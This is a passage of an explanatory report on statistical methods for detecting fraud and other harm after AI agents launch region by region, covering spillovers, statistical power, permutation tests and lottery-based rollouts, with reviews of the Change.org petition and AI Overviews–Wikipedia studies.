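Downloadable models are harder still to account for. Anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can build an agent on one, and no company can close the account of someone who uses it for fraud. Offenders therefore have more reason than shoppers to choose such an agent. If they already use one, the launch of a commercial agent may add little to what they can do. Downloadable agents may already have increased fraud everywhere, but comparing regions can't reveal an increase that happened in all of them.

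### Remedies and their costs

One way to account for cross-border harm is to count each fraud in the region of the agent account involved, instead of the region where the victim lives. In the first example, the 3 reports from abroad would then count towards the launched region. But linking each fraud to an account requires the developer's cooperation, and offenders may use stolen accounts or lie about where they live. The linked cases would also include frauds that would have happened without the agent. Account records are more useful for finding evaders, such as a British resident with a Canadian account, and removing their losses from the British figures.

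Researchers can also drop the comparison regions that the launch is most likely to affect. Butts shows that this removes the bias if the remaining regions are unaffected and would have followed parallel trends. His method works with any measure of distance. For online fraud, a shared language may matter more than a shared border, because a scam message in English can reach Australia as easily as Canada.

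The regions most exposed to spillovers are often the most similar to the launch region in other ways, as *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) points out. Dropping them leaves fewer regions for comparison, which makes the estimate less precise, and the remaining regions may follow different trends. Two studies of an American programme for poor neighbourhoods, which Butts discusses, illustrate the problem. One compared the chosen neighbourhoods with mostly distant ones whose applications had failed, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of the boundary and found no significant effect. Benefits that spilled over the boundary could explain the difference, but so could different trends in the distant neighbourhoods.

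Measuring evasion is cheaper. Search data like those of Lang and colleagues are public and can track interest in the agent, its rivals and VPNs. But they don't measure how many people gain access, so a survey in the comparison region is better. If 20 of 2,000 randomly chosen adults say they use the agent, the 95% confidence interval for evasion runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. If the other figures in the earlier evasion example were exact, this range would put the effect on users between about 55 and 69 extra reports per 100,000. Some evaders may not admit to breaking the rules, and the survey wouldn't reach offenders.

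The most informative option is to compare regions by their exposure to the launched one. Suppose the first example also has a third region, where criminals from the launched region rarely operate, and reports there rise by only 2. Subtracting this rise gives a spillover of 5 − 2 = 3 in the exposed region and a total effect of 6 − 2 = 4 in the launched region. With many regions, a researcher can group them by exposure and estimate the spillover at each level. For fraud, exposure could be the share of a region's stolen payments that went to accounts in the launched region during the year before the launch, since the agent may have changed later figures.

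If the exposure measure is wrong, the comparison group can include regions that the launch affected. Celli and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations with American counties. They made spillovers reach only adjoining counties but classified counties by whether their centres were within 30 or 60 kilometres of a treated county, so spillovers affected some of the comparison counties.

When every region is exposed, comparing regions can't recover the total effect. Celli and colleagues propose forecasting each region's outcome from its own past and subtracting the forecast from the actual outcome. Researchers don't need to know how harm spreads to use this method, and adding up the results for all regions includes the spillovers. But it works only if the outcome would have stayed predictable without the agent, which is most plausible over short periods. The method is in effect a more careful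 before-and-after comparison, so a study of Muse would attribute any unexpected change in fraud that autumn to Muse, including the effects of rival agents.

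## Working out how small a harm the design could detect

Even with a fair comparison and no spillovers, a study can miss harm that is too small to stand out from ordinary changes in fraud. Researchers should therefore calculate the minimum detectable effect before they start. This is the smallest true effect the study would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. The minimum detectable effect can be discouragingly large when few people use the agent.

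### Why millions of users are not enough

Suppose a region with ten million adults has 4,000 fraud reports a month. If the reports were independent, chance would typically move this number by about √4,000 = 63, or 1.6%. But some events affect reports across the whole region, such as a gang's wave of scam messages or a news story that prompts victims to come forward. If these shocks typically move the monthly number by 4.7%, the total noise is √(1.6² + 4.7²), or about 5%.

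In a region ten times as large, the chance part shrinks to 0.5%, but the total noise only falls to about 4.7%, because shocks that affect everyone in a region don't average out, however many people live there.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of software editing, gives the standard formula for this loss of information. A group of m correlated observations is worth only

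m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the fraud example, ρ is only about 0.0000009. Yet ten million adults are worth just 1 million independent ones, and 100 million adults are worth 1.1 million.

### From noise to a minimum detectable effect

If several regions launch on the same date, the standard error of a difference-in-differences estimate is approximately

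SE = s × √[(1/N1 + 1/N0) × (1/T1 + 1/T0)]

Here s is the noise in one region in one month, after removing the region and month constants. N1 and N0 are the numbers of launched and comparison regions, and T1 and T0 are the numbers of months after and before the launch.

The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the general formula, which adds two values from the normal distribution, here 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further from zero for 80% of estimates to pass that threshold.

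Suppose s is 5%, and one region launches while 20 others wait. The researcher has data for 12 months before the launch and 3 months after it, about as long as the EU waited for Muse. Then

SE = 5% × √[(1 + 1/20) × (1/3 + 1/12)] = 3.3%

and the minimum detectable effect is 9.3%.

The agent in the original invented example raised fraud reports by 4.5%. This design would detect an effect of that size only about 28% of the time. When it did, the estimate would exaggerate the harm, because an estimate has to be at least 6.5% to be significant.

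### How low uptake hides harm to users

The 9.3% is a rise in fraud across the whole region. If the agent harms only its users, and they had the same risk of fraud as other adults before the launch, their risk would have to rise by 9.3% divided by uptake for the design to detect the harm. At 2% uptake, their risk would have to rise by about 460%, to 5.6 times its old level. At 40% uptake, a rise of 23% would be enough.

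Muse's uptake so far appears to be closer to 1%. A few weeks after its launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse at least once a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts. But counting accounts instead of active users would overstate the study's sensitivity.

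The uptake rate of ChatGPT agent depends heavily on which users are counted. The agent peaked at 4 million weekly users around its launch, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. That was 11% of paying ChatGPT users but 0.6% of all ChatGPT users. A few months later, weekly users had fallen below 1 million.

OpenAI's newer agents, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, have more users, with a combined total of over 35 million a week in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). This is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Next Web (2026) cautioned that an earlier count of the same kind was an unaudited company estimate.

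The last column of the table applies the 9.3% to each group, assuming that uptake in the launched region matches the figure shown.

| Agent | Group | Weekly uptake | Users' risk needed for detection, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, autumn 2026 | Adults in the United States and Canada | 1% | 10 times |
| ChatGPT agent, at its peak | All ChatGPT users | 0.6% | 17 times |
| ChatGPT agent, at its peak | Paying ChatGPT users | 11% | 1.8 times |
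| ChatGPT Work and Codex, September 2026 | All ChatGPT users | 3% | 4 times |

Uptake can be higher still in professional groups. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. These agents mostly write code, so the figures are more useful for a study of costly errors at work than for one of shopping fraud.

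Estimates from a narrower group are noisier because it has fewer fraud reports. Suppose all 200,000 users in the region of ten million belong to a group of 500,000 adults, such as those who already paid for a chatbot before the launch. Uptake in the group is 40%, but the group has only 200 fraud reports a month, so s rises from 5% to 8.5%. The minimum detectable effect is then 15.7%, which means users' risk would have to rise by 39% to be detected, instead of the 23% that would be enough if s had stayed at 5%. This is still far below the 460% needed when studying the whole region. The researcher also needs to be able to identify the same kind of group in the comparison regions.

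### When one month resembles the next

The formula for the standard error assumes that noise is independent across regions and months. But a scam wave often lasts several months, so three months of data after a launch contain less information than three independent months would. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring months, 0.25 between months two apart, and so on. In the example with 20 comparison regions, the minimum detectable effect then rises from 9.3% to about 12%. For launches on several dates, *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects* (2021) provides formulas that allow for such correlation.

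Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, used simulations to measure how correlation between periods affects the chance of detecting an effect. With 500 units, such as customers or firms, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that chance was 92% when periods were independent, 76% when the correlation between neighbouring periods was 0.5, and 70% when it was 0.7.

Short series also make the correlation look smaller than it is. When Ghose Chowdhury estimated it from five periods before the launch, a true correlation of 0.3 came out as about −0.12. In one of the designs, a researcher who planned with that estimate would have expected a 93% chance of detecting the effect, but the real chance was 80%.

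Missing data further reduce the chance of detecting a harm in studies that survey the same people repeatedly. In the simulations, losing 30% of observations at random typically lowered that chance by 8 to 11 percentage points. The problem was worse when people in the treated group were more likely to drop out after a bad outcome. If fraud victims who used an agent stop answering the survey, the agent will look safer than it is, and a larger sample won't correct this.

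Simulating the study on past data avoids most of these assumptions. The researcher adds, say, 5% to one region's reports in an earlier autumn, runs the whole analysis and checks whether it finds the effect. Repeating this for other regions, years and effect sizes shows which effects the analysis finds 80% of the time. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) ran a similar simulation for an experiment with only 12 clusters of data. For some outcomes, its analysis found even effects of ten standard errors less than 80% of the time.

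### Testing with one launched region

Researchers usually calculate standard errors clustered by region, which allow for correlation between months, but these fail badly when only one region launches. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a comparison of one treated unit with 100 untreated ones, with no treatment effect. A test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%.

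This happens because the estimated effect fits the one launched region's change perfectly, leaving no unexplained variation there, so the calculation includes no noise from that region. In the example with 20 comparison regions, the clustered standard error would be about 0.7%, when the true one is 3.3%, so a chance rise of 2% would look highly significant.

A permutation test measures the noise from the comparison regions instead:

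1. For each of the 21 regions, calculate the change in average fraud reports from before the launch to after it.
2. Subtract the average change in the other 20 regions, as if that region had been the one to launch.
3. Count how many of the 21 results are at least as far from zero as the result for the region that really launched, including that region itself.
4. Divide this count by 21 to get the p-value.

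If the launched region has the most extreme result of the 21 regions, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. It can't be lower, because the launched region would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first even if the launch had no effect. If it ranks second, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. Alvarez and colleagues therefore say that a test at the 5% level needs at least 20 comparison regions. In the example, requiring the launched region to rank first raises the minimum detectable effect from 9.3% to about 10%.

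Each region contributes a single change, so correlation between months does not invalidate this test. But the test assumes that the noise is similar in all regions. Small countries usually have noisier fraud figures than large ones, so the test gives too many false alarms when the launched region is small and misses too many real harms when it is large. Alvarez and colleagues describe a way to estimate how noise depends on population and rescale each region's change accordingly.

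A national scam wave would affect many US states at once, so splitting Muse's American launch by state would not produce 50 independent launches. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2020) shows that some methods that work for one launched region can fail for several if their noise is correlated. The 27 EU countries also share some shocks, so they may provide less information than 27 independent regions would.

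Comparing Canada with the UK leaves only two regions, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/2. A researcher can instead compare the gap between the two countries after the launch with the gap in earlier periods of the same length. The countries' launches were 67 days apart, so 20 earlier periods would require about 3.7 years of data. This method assumes that the noise was similar throughout, which is doubtful because the UK replaced its fraud reporting service in January 2026.

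The comparison is also imprecise: with two months of data after the launch, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 15%. If 1% of people in Canada used Muse, their risk would have had to rise to about 16 times its old level for the effect to be detectable. Canada and the UK may be the fairest comparison for Muse, but any realistic harm to users would almost certainly be too small to detect in their national fraud totals.

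### Rare and severe harms

Some harms are so rare that none may occur before the comparison ends. Suppose an agent causes one user in a million to lose their life savings each year. With 3 million users over 90 days, the expected number of cases is 3 × 90/365 = 0.74. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.74), or 48%.

Even if investigators examined every such loss and found none caused by the agent, the true rate of harm could still be above one in a million. When the expected number of cases is 3, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. The 95% upper limit is therefore 3 / 0.74, or about four cases per million users a year.

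A regional comparison is far less sensitive, because people also lose their savings without agents. If 100 people in the region normally lose their savings over the same period, chance alone moves that number by about 10. Even if the baseline were known perfectly, the agent would have to cause about 28 extra cases for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

Rare harms can cost as much in total as common ones. Suppose one agent causes 1 in 100 users to lose $500 over three months, while another causes 1 in 100,000 to lose $500,000. Both cost $5 per user on average. If the region has 200,000 users and every victim reports the fraud, the first agent adds 2,000 reports to the usual 12,000, a rise of 17%. The second adds two, which no regional comparison could detect. For harms this rare, investigating individual cases is much more informative, though it can't always establish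 what would have happened without the agent.

### Reporting a null result

A study that finds no significant effect should report which harms it has ruled out. Suppose the design with 20 comparison regions estimates a rise in fraud of 1%, with a standard error of 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.5% to 7.5%. In a region with 4,000 fraud reports a month, the data rule out an increase of more than about 300 a month, but not a smaller one.

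At 2% uptake, the upper limit means that users' risk could have risen to 4.7 times its old level. The lower limit, a regional fall of 5.5%, would require fraud against users to fall by 275%, which is impossible. The data are compatible with an agent that prevents all fraud against its users and with one that more than quadruples it. A headline saying that the agent "does not increase fraud" would be seriously misleading.

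With one launched region, the researcher can get the interval from the permutation test by subtracting a hypothetical effect, such as 3%, from that region's reports after the launch and running the test again. The interval contains every hypothetical effect that the test does not reject.

Some studies calculate their power after the fact, treating the estimated effect as the true one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* notes that this adds no information beyond the p-value. The minimum detectable effect is more useful because it doesn't depend on the estimate. If the agent is harmless, the minimum detectable effect is also the smallest harm the study has an 80% chance of ruling out. A regulator who considers a 5% rise in fraud unacceptable should therefore not expect reassurance from a study with a minimum detectable effect of 9.3%.

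### What raises power most

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. It assumes independent noise and, unless stated otherwise, 2% uptake.

| Change to the design | Minimum detectable effect in the region or group | Users' risk needed for detection, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 5.6 times |
| 200 comparison regions instead of 20 | 9.1% | 5.5 times |
| Ten times as many adults in every region | 8.8% | 5.4 times |
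| 24 months before the launch instead of 12 | 8.8% | 5.4 times |
| 6 months after the launch instead of 3 | 7.2% | 4.6 times |
| Half the noise | 4.6% | 3.3 times |
| 5 launched regions instead of 1 | 4.5% | 3.3 times |
| 4% uptake instead of 2% | 9.3% | 3.3 times |
| Only the group of 500,000 with 40% uptake | 15.7% | 1.4 times |

Adding comparison regions barely helps once there are 20, because most of the remaining noise comes from the single launched region. Adding launched regions helps much more, provided each has its own shocks. It also greatly lowers the smallest possible p-value, since there are 53,130 ways to choose 5 regions out of 25. But the company decides how many regions launch together, and a researcher can rarely change that.

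A researcher does choose which people and which frauds to count. Suppose fake-shop cases make up 400 of the region's 4,000 monthly reports, and the agent affects no other kind of fraud. If the researcher counts all reports, the agent would have to add about 370 cases a month for the design to detect the harm. Counting only fake-shop reports raises the noise from 5% to 6.9%, but the minimum detectable effect falls to 12.7% of 400, or about 51 cases a month. Dividing months into weeks helps much less, because it doesn't lengthen the period after the launch and the weeks within a scam wave resemble each other.

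## Two finished studies of AI features launched region by region

Researchers have used regional launches to study Google's AI Overviews and an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. Neither feature is an agent, and neither study measured fraud or costly errors. But both applied most steps of the design to real data, so they show where it tends to go wrong.

### A writing tool that reached Australia late

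Change.org's tool drafts a whole petition from a short description of a cause. The company tested it on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada from April 2023 and launched it fully there in October. Australians got it in late December, which left eleven full weeks for a comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* reports launch dates confirmed by the company and attributes the Australian delay to internal logistics. The delay therefore probably had nothing to do with how well Australian petitions were doing, which makes this launch a better natural experiment than most.

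The company shared no data, so the researchers collected 1.5 million public petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis uses 361,635 of them, all in English and from the four countries. They preregistered the analysis, filing a plan for it in advance. Their main outcome was whether a petition drew a comment within 30 days. Signatures on the site, unlike comments, are not dated, so nobody can tell how many a petition had after a month. The researchers departed from their plan in three ways, including dropping very short petitions, and they explain each change. Results were similar when they put the short petitions back.

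They also had to leave out the 26 weeks of testing, because only Change.org knew which users had the tool then. The trends therefore have to stay parallel through a half-year gap between the end of the baseline and the full launch. To check for seasonal differences, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tool had launched in October 2022, again skipping the six months before the launch date. They found no significant effects.

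With the real dates, the tool clearly changed the text. The median petition grew by about 54 words (95% confidence interval 47 to 60), from 110 before the tool. Petitions also became more alike: their average similarity rose by 0.056 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share that drew a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points from a baseline of 35%, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. This is good evidence against a large improvement, but it can't show whether the tool made no difference or made petitions less successful.

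### What one comparison country allows

The 361,635 petitions provide far less information than a sample of that size usually would. For most outcomes, the main analysis reduces them to one figure for each country and week, and only one of the four countries, Australia, lacked the tool. Australia contributed 20,243 petitions, or about 200 a week. Over eleven weeks, chance alone would typically move its share of petitions with a comment by about 1 percentage point. Anything that happened only in Australia would add to this error. For example, its national referendum on 14 October 2023 may have changed what people petitioned about or how readily others responded.

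The researchers also compared Australia with each of the other three countries separately and got consistent results. That consistency is weaker confirmation than it seems, because anything peculiar to Australia would affect all three comparisons. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends didn't match those of the early-launch countries well enough for the main analysis. The researchers included them in a synthetic control analysis, which found an effect in the same direction but could still rely partly on Australia.

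The reported interval for comments doesn't fully reflect this problem. The researchers clustered standard errors by month, which treats an Australian shock lasting all eleven weeks as several independent shocks. Clustering by country widens the interval to between −8.3 and 3.3 points, but the researchers warn that four countries are too few for this method to be reliable. A permutation test wouldn't help, because with four countries its p-value can't be lower than 1/4.

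The choice of clustering matters even more for signatures. The share of petitions with at least ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.001 when clustering by month and 0.074 when clustering by country. The evidence that the tool did damage is therefore weak.

One comparison country is enough to show the tool's effect on the text of petitions. The word "implement" appeared in fewer than 1% of petition titles before the tool and in 4% to 5% afterwards. Its use jumped in October in the three countries where the tool launched first, and around December in Australia, when the tool arrived there. Both jumps are very unlikely to have matched the launches by chance. Researchers studying an agent can look for a similar jump when the comparison region gets access, if the effect appears quickly.

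The results for comments are also sensitive to small choices. In the 2025 version of the study, most weekly estimates after the launch were about 5 points below the baseline, yet the average fall was only 1.1 points. The weekly estimates used a single week as their baseline, and that week was probably unusual. In the current version, the average fall is 2.5 points, although the number of petitions after the launch changed only from 42,100 to 42,111. The researchers now group the petitions into eleven weeks instead of ten, and may have made other changes too.

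Another comparison looks at people who wrote two petitions. Among those who had the tool only for their second, the share of petitions with a comment fell significantly, from 40.5% to 35.7%. Among those who had it for neither, the fall was not significant. But the two falls don't differ significantly, so this comparison adds little evidence against the tool.

Australians could also write petitions with ChatGPT or other AI tools. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written petitions, and in the last week of the comparison it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the launched countries and 27.7% in Australia. Some of these were flagged wrongly, since the classifier had also flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The launch raised the share of AI-written petitions by about 40 points. If the tool affected only the petitions written with it, it changed their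 chance of getting a comment by −2.5 / 0.40 ≈ −6 points, with an interval from about −16 to 3.

### AI Overviews and visits to Wikipedia

Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches on 22 March 2024 and launched them for all American users on 15 May. The summaries reached Britain, India, Japan and other countries in August, more than 100 countries in October, and the EU in March 2025. Publishers feared that people who read the summaries would stop visiting the websites being summarized. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tested this on Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*.

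The data did not show which country readers were in, so the study used language as a stand-in. It treated the English edition as having AI Overviews from May 2024, and the German and French editions as not having them that year. It compared monthly visits from search engines to the same articles across languages from December 2023 to December 2024, using 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs. Poisson regression estimated that English visits fell 5.45% relative to German (95% confidence interval about 3% to 8%) and 4.82% relative to French (about 2% to 7%).

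Language is an imperfect stand-in for access to AI Overviews because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and got the feature later or not at all that year. Suppose 60% of English search visits came from places with AI Overviews, and no German ones did. A measured fall of 5.45% would then mean a fall of 5.45 / 0.6 = 9.1% where the feature was available. French speakers outside the EU may also have received AI Overviews in October, which would further reduce the measured fall.

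A test for a linear difference in trends before the launch found nothing significant, but the event study showed several significant deviations. English visits had been rising relative to French ones. If that rise would have continued without AI Overviews, the fall was about 11% instead of 4.82%. For German, extending the earlier trend hardly changes the estimate.

A more serious weakness is that the data include only five months before the launch, all in winter and spring, so they can't show how the gap between the languages normally changes in summer. American schools, for example, start their summer break weeks earlier than most German ones, and pupils probably account for many visits. The researchers' check using a false launch date in March 2024 showed no sign of an early drop, but it can't reveal a summer difference either, and it overlaps with Google's own test. Repeating the comparison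 for May 2023 would be much more informative.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also calculated how far the trends would have to diverge before the result stopped being significant. In terms of the M explained earlier, the average fall from May to December remains significant up to M = 0.40 for German and 0.35 for French. They consider this robust because the departures could add up over eight months. If the trends diverged every month by 0.4 times the largest earlier change, always in the same direction, the average departure would be 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 times that change. This is a reasonable argument against random fluctuations, but a seasonal difference could last for several months.

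### How a fall of 15% became one of 5%

An earlier version of the study, from April 2026, reported a fall of about 15%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) accurately cited that figure in May, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have since changed both the data and the method.

The April version counted all daily page views, not only visits from search. It compared 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and it dated access from the start of Google's test in March. It also assumed parallel trends in absolute terms, while the current version assumes them in percentage terms. The April version's own averages show how much this matters:

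| Average daily views per article | Before 22 March 2024 | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| The four other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Subtracting the absolute changes gives −242 − (−21) = −221 views a day, which is 15% of 1,458. Comparing the proportional changes gives 0.834 / 0.865 = 0.964, a fall of about 3.6%. Views fell by similar percentages in both groups, but English articles started with almost ten times as many views, so subtracting absolute changes makes nearly the whole English decline look like an effect of AI Overviews.

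The April version already included a Poisson regression, which gave a fall of 3.5%, but only as a robustness check. The researchers had preferred absolute numbers partly because a publisher's advertising income depends on how many views it gets. That is a reason to report the result in views, but researchers can do so by estimating a percentage change and converting it, without assuming that English articles would otherwise have lost only 21 views a day.

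The way the April version selected articles probably made the problem worse. An article qualified if it had been among the 1,000 most viewed in any of the five languages on at least one day before the launch. Many articles make the list because of a news event or a new film, then lose readers whether or not AI Overviews exist. These declines differed across languages, so even the proportional result depends heavily on the comparison language. The next table shows that result for each comparison language, calculated from the averages in the April version.

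| Comparison language | Change in its own views | English views relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −9% | −9% |
| Portuguese | −10% | −8% |
| Indonesian | −27% | +14% |
| Hindi | −38% | +35% |

The current version selects articles more carefully. It requires only that both language versions had published search counts in every month before the launch, and Wikipedia publishes any count of at least ten. The researchers had to fill in missing counts for months after the launch, but the results were almost the same whether they used zero or ten. Visits from search are also a better outcome to measure, because AI Overviews should mainly affect people who arrive from search.

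The result still depends on the comparison language. A separate comparison with 315,054 Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%, but it ends in July because Japan got AI Overviews in August. Its confidence interval is far from those for German and French. The shorter period and seasonal patterns in Japan may explain some of the difference. The estimates of about 5% are more credible than the original 15%, but the range of plausible effects is wider than their confidence intervals. A randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. This supports the direction of the Wikipedia result but doesn't establish its size, because the experiment did not measure visits to Wikipedia specifically.

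The revision also changes the estimated loss of traffic. The April estimate implied a loss of 11.5 million page views a day. The current one implies a loss of about 100 million search visits a month, or 3.3 million a day, across roughly ten times as many articles.

### What a study of an agent would lack

Both studies had outcomes that were public, dated and plentiful. Records of fraud usually have none of these advantages.

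| | Change.org | AI Overviews | Fraud involving an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the data | Anyone | Anyone | Mostly banks, police and consumer agencies |
| Date of the outcome | Day of the comment | Month of the visit | Often the day of the report, not of the fraud |
| Amount of data | 361,635 petitions, about a third with a comment | About 1.9 billion search visits to English articles a month | Often only thousands of reports a month |
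| Location | Country of the petition's author | Language only | Usually the victim's country |
| Exposure after launch | About two thirds of petitions AI-written | Automatic for some searches | About 1% of adults for Muse |

The factor in the last row most affects what a study can detect. Unlike agents, AI Overviews appear without anyone choosing them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in the United States in spring 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

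The standard error of the English–German estimate is about 1.2%, so the minimum detectable effect is about 3.3%. Even if a study of Muse somehow measured fraud reports that precisely, at 1% uptake users' risk of fraud would have to rise to about 4.3 times its old level to be detectable. The Change.org study was less precise, with a minimum detectable effect for comments of about 5 points, or 15% of the baseline, even though most petitions in the launched countries were AI-written by the end.

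Harm from an agent is also more like a petition's comments than its text, because it depends on fraudsters, banks and users as well as on the agent.

Public data also make mistakes easier to find. Readers of the April version of the Wikipedia study could calculate from its averages that the 15% figure depended on comparing absolute changes. If a bank allows researchers to publish only a final estimate, readers can't check a fraud study this way. Researchers should therefore get permission to publish at least the average for each region before and after the launch.

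## Planning a launch so that its harm can be measured

Researchers who study a launch afterwards have to accept the company's choices about the order of regions, the length of the gaps between regional launches and the product updates. A company could plan these before launch so that the comparison between regions is fair, and a regulator could ask it to.

### Drawing the launch order by lot

If a lottery decides which regions get the agent first, the order can't depend on fraud, demand or payment systems. Early and late regions will still differ, but only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large chance differences are likely to be. They don't have to argue that the regions would have followed parallel trends without the agent.

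With few regions, a simple lottery could easily put all the high-fraud ones in the same wave. It is safer to sort regions into groups with similar fraud levels, shopping seasons and languages, then draw the launch order at random within each group.

A company can create more regions by dividing countries into provinces and granting access by home address. Provinces of one country mostly share the same laws, holidays and fraud reporting service, and many of the same shocks. In the earlier example, a region with 4,000 fraud reports a month had 5% noise, mostly from shocks that affected the whole region. If the company compares one month's reports from that region with those from another like it, the noise is 5% × √2 = 7.1%. Suppose the company instead divides the region into ten equal provinces and launches in five. If the shocks affect all ten equally, they cancel out in the comparison, leaving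 only chance variation of about 5% per province. The noise then falls to 5% × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 3.2%. But evasion and spillovers are more likely between neighbouring provinces. For example, someone could sign up with a relative's address.

Random timing also allows a more precise estimate, as Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show. With one launch date, their estimator is

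estimate = gap after launch − β × gap before launch.

Difference-in-differences always subtracts the full pre-launch gap between the launched regions and the others (β = 1). When a lottery chooses the launched regions, that gap is zero on average, so any fixed β gives the right answer on average, and researchers can choose the one with the least noise. Suppose the launched regions had, by chance, 2 more reports per 100,000 adults than the others before the launch, and 5 more afterwards. Difference-in-differences gives 5 − 2 = 3. If such chance gaps usually shrink by half over the period, β should be 0.5, and the estimate is 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.

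Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a training programme that reached Chicago police officers on randomised dates. The original study had reported large falls in complaints and use of force, but they found a statistical error that had inflated these estimates. After the correction, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method showed no significant effect on complaints but could not rule out a fall of up to 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's method, which uses the randomised dates to gain precision, ruled out any fall larger than 13%.

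The new method estimates β from the data, and its confidence intervals assume many units at each launch date. With only a dozen regions, it is better to choose β from earlier years' data and use a permutation test.

### Twelve regions in three waves

Suppose an agent will launch in 12 regions, each with ten million adults. The company sorts the regions into four groups of three and randomly orders the regions within each group, so that each wave has four regions, one from each group. The waves are four months apart to give most victims time to report fraud before the company decides on the next wave.

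The invented figures below show how much monthly fraud reports changed between the year before the first wave and the four months after it.

| Group | Launched in wave 1 | Waiting for wave 2 | Waiting for wave 3 | Launched minus average of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9% | +3% | +5% | 5 points |
| B | +12% | +2% | +6% | 8 points |
| C | +3% | +4% | 0% | 1 point |
| D | +7% | +2% | 0% | 6 points |

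The average difference is 5 percentage points. The lottery could have produced 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 first waves, all equally likely. A researcher can repeat the calculation for each of them, as if those four regions had launched. Only two give an average at least 5 points from zero: the real one, and the one in which group C's +4% region launches instead of its +3% region. The p-value is therefore 2/81, or 0.025. Unlike the permutation test for a launch without a lottery, this test is valid even if some regions are noisier than others.

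The second wave adds less information. When it is compared with the four regions still waiting, there are only 16 possible draws. Swapping every pair reverses the sign of the result but not its size, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. After the third wave, no regions are left for comparison.

With 5% noise and a year of earlier data, the first wave has a minimum detectable effect of about 5%, roughly half that of the earlier design with one launched region. A lottery makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of low uptake. At 2% uptake, users' risk of fraud would still have to rise to about 3.5 times its old level to be detectable.

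### Holding back some users

A company can solve that problem by randomising people as well as regions. At 2% uptake, 800,000 people in the first four regions would sign up. Suppose the company gives the agent to a random 90% of them and asks the other 10%, the holdout group, to wait four months. Everyone in both groups signed up, so people who don't want the agent no longer dilute the effect.

If the usual risk is 40 reports per 100,000 people a month and the agent is harmless, there would be about 1,150 reports among users and 130 in the holdout group. Comparing these groups could detect a rise in users' risk of about 26% or more, while the regional comparison could detect only a rise of 250% or more. The holdout comparison requires matching fraud reports to individual accounts, and the effect will look smaller if people in the holdout group use a rival agent.

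Online platforms already run trials of this kind. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AI features on a retail platform with millions of users, but the tests measured sales rather than harm. *When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) reports a trial of AI-generated refunds with nearly one million customers. The treatment group could get a partial refund without returning the product, while the control group had to send it back. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of letting AI make the decision from the effect of a more convenient refund.

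Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, tested an agentic customer-service system with 647 workers for 17 days in August 2024, according to the Tuck School of Business article *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI in chats that were suitable for it and handled the rest. They took over from the AI when an algorithm flagged a chat or when they noticed it going wrong.

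The trial covered 680,676 chats, but fewer than 10% were suitable for the AI. If workers in both groups had similar workloads, the AI handled at most about 32,000. Averaging over all the chats would therefore dilute the AI's effect more than tenfold, much as low uptake dilutes an effect measured across a region. Taobao also randomised workers rather than chats, so the trial provides less information than one that randomised the same number of chats would.

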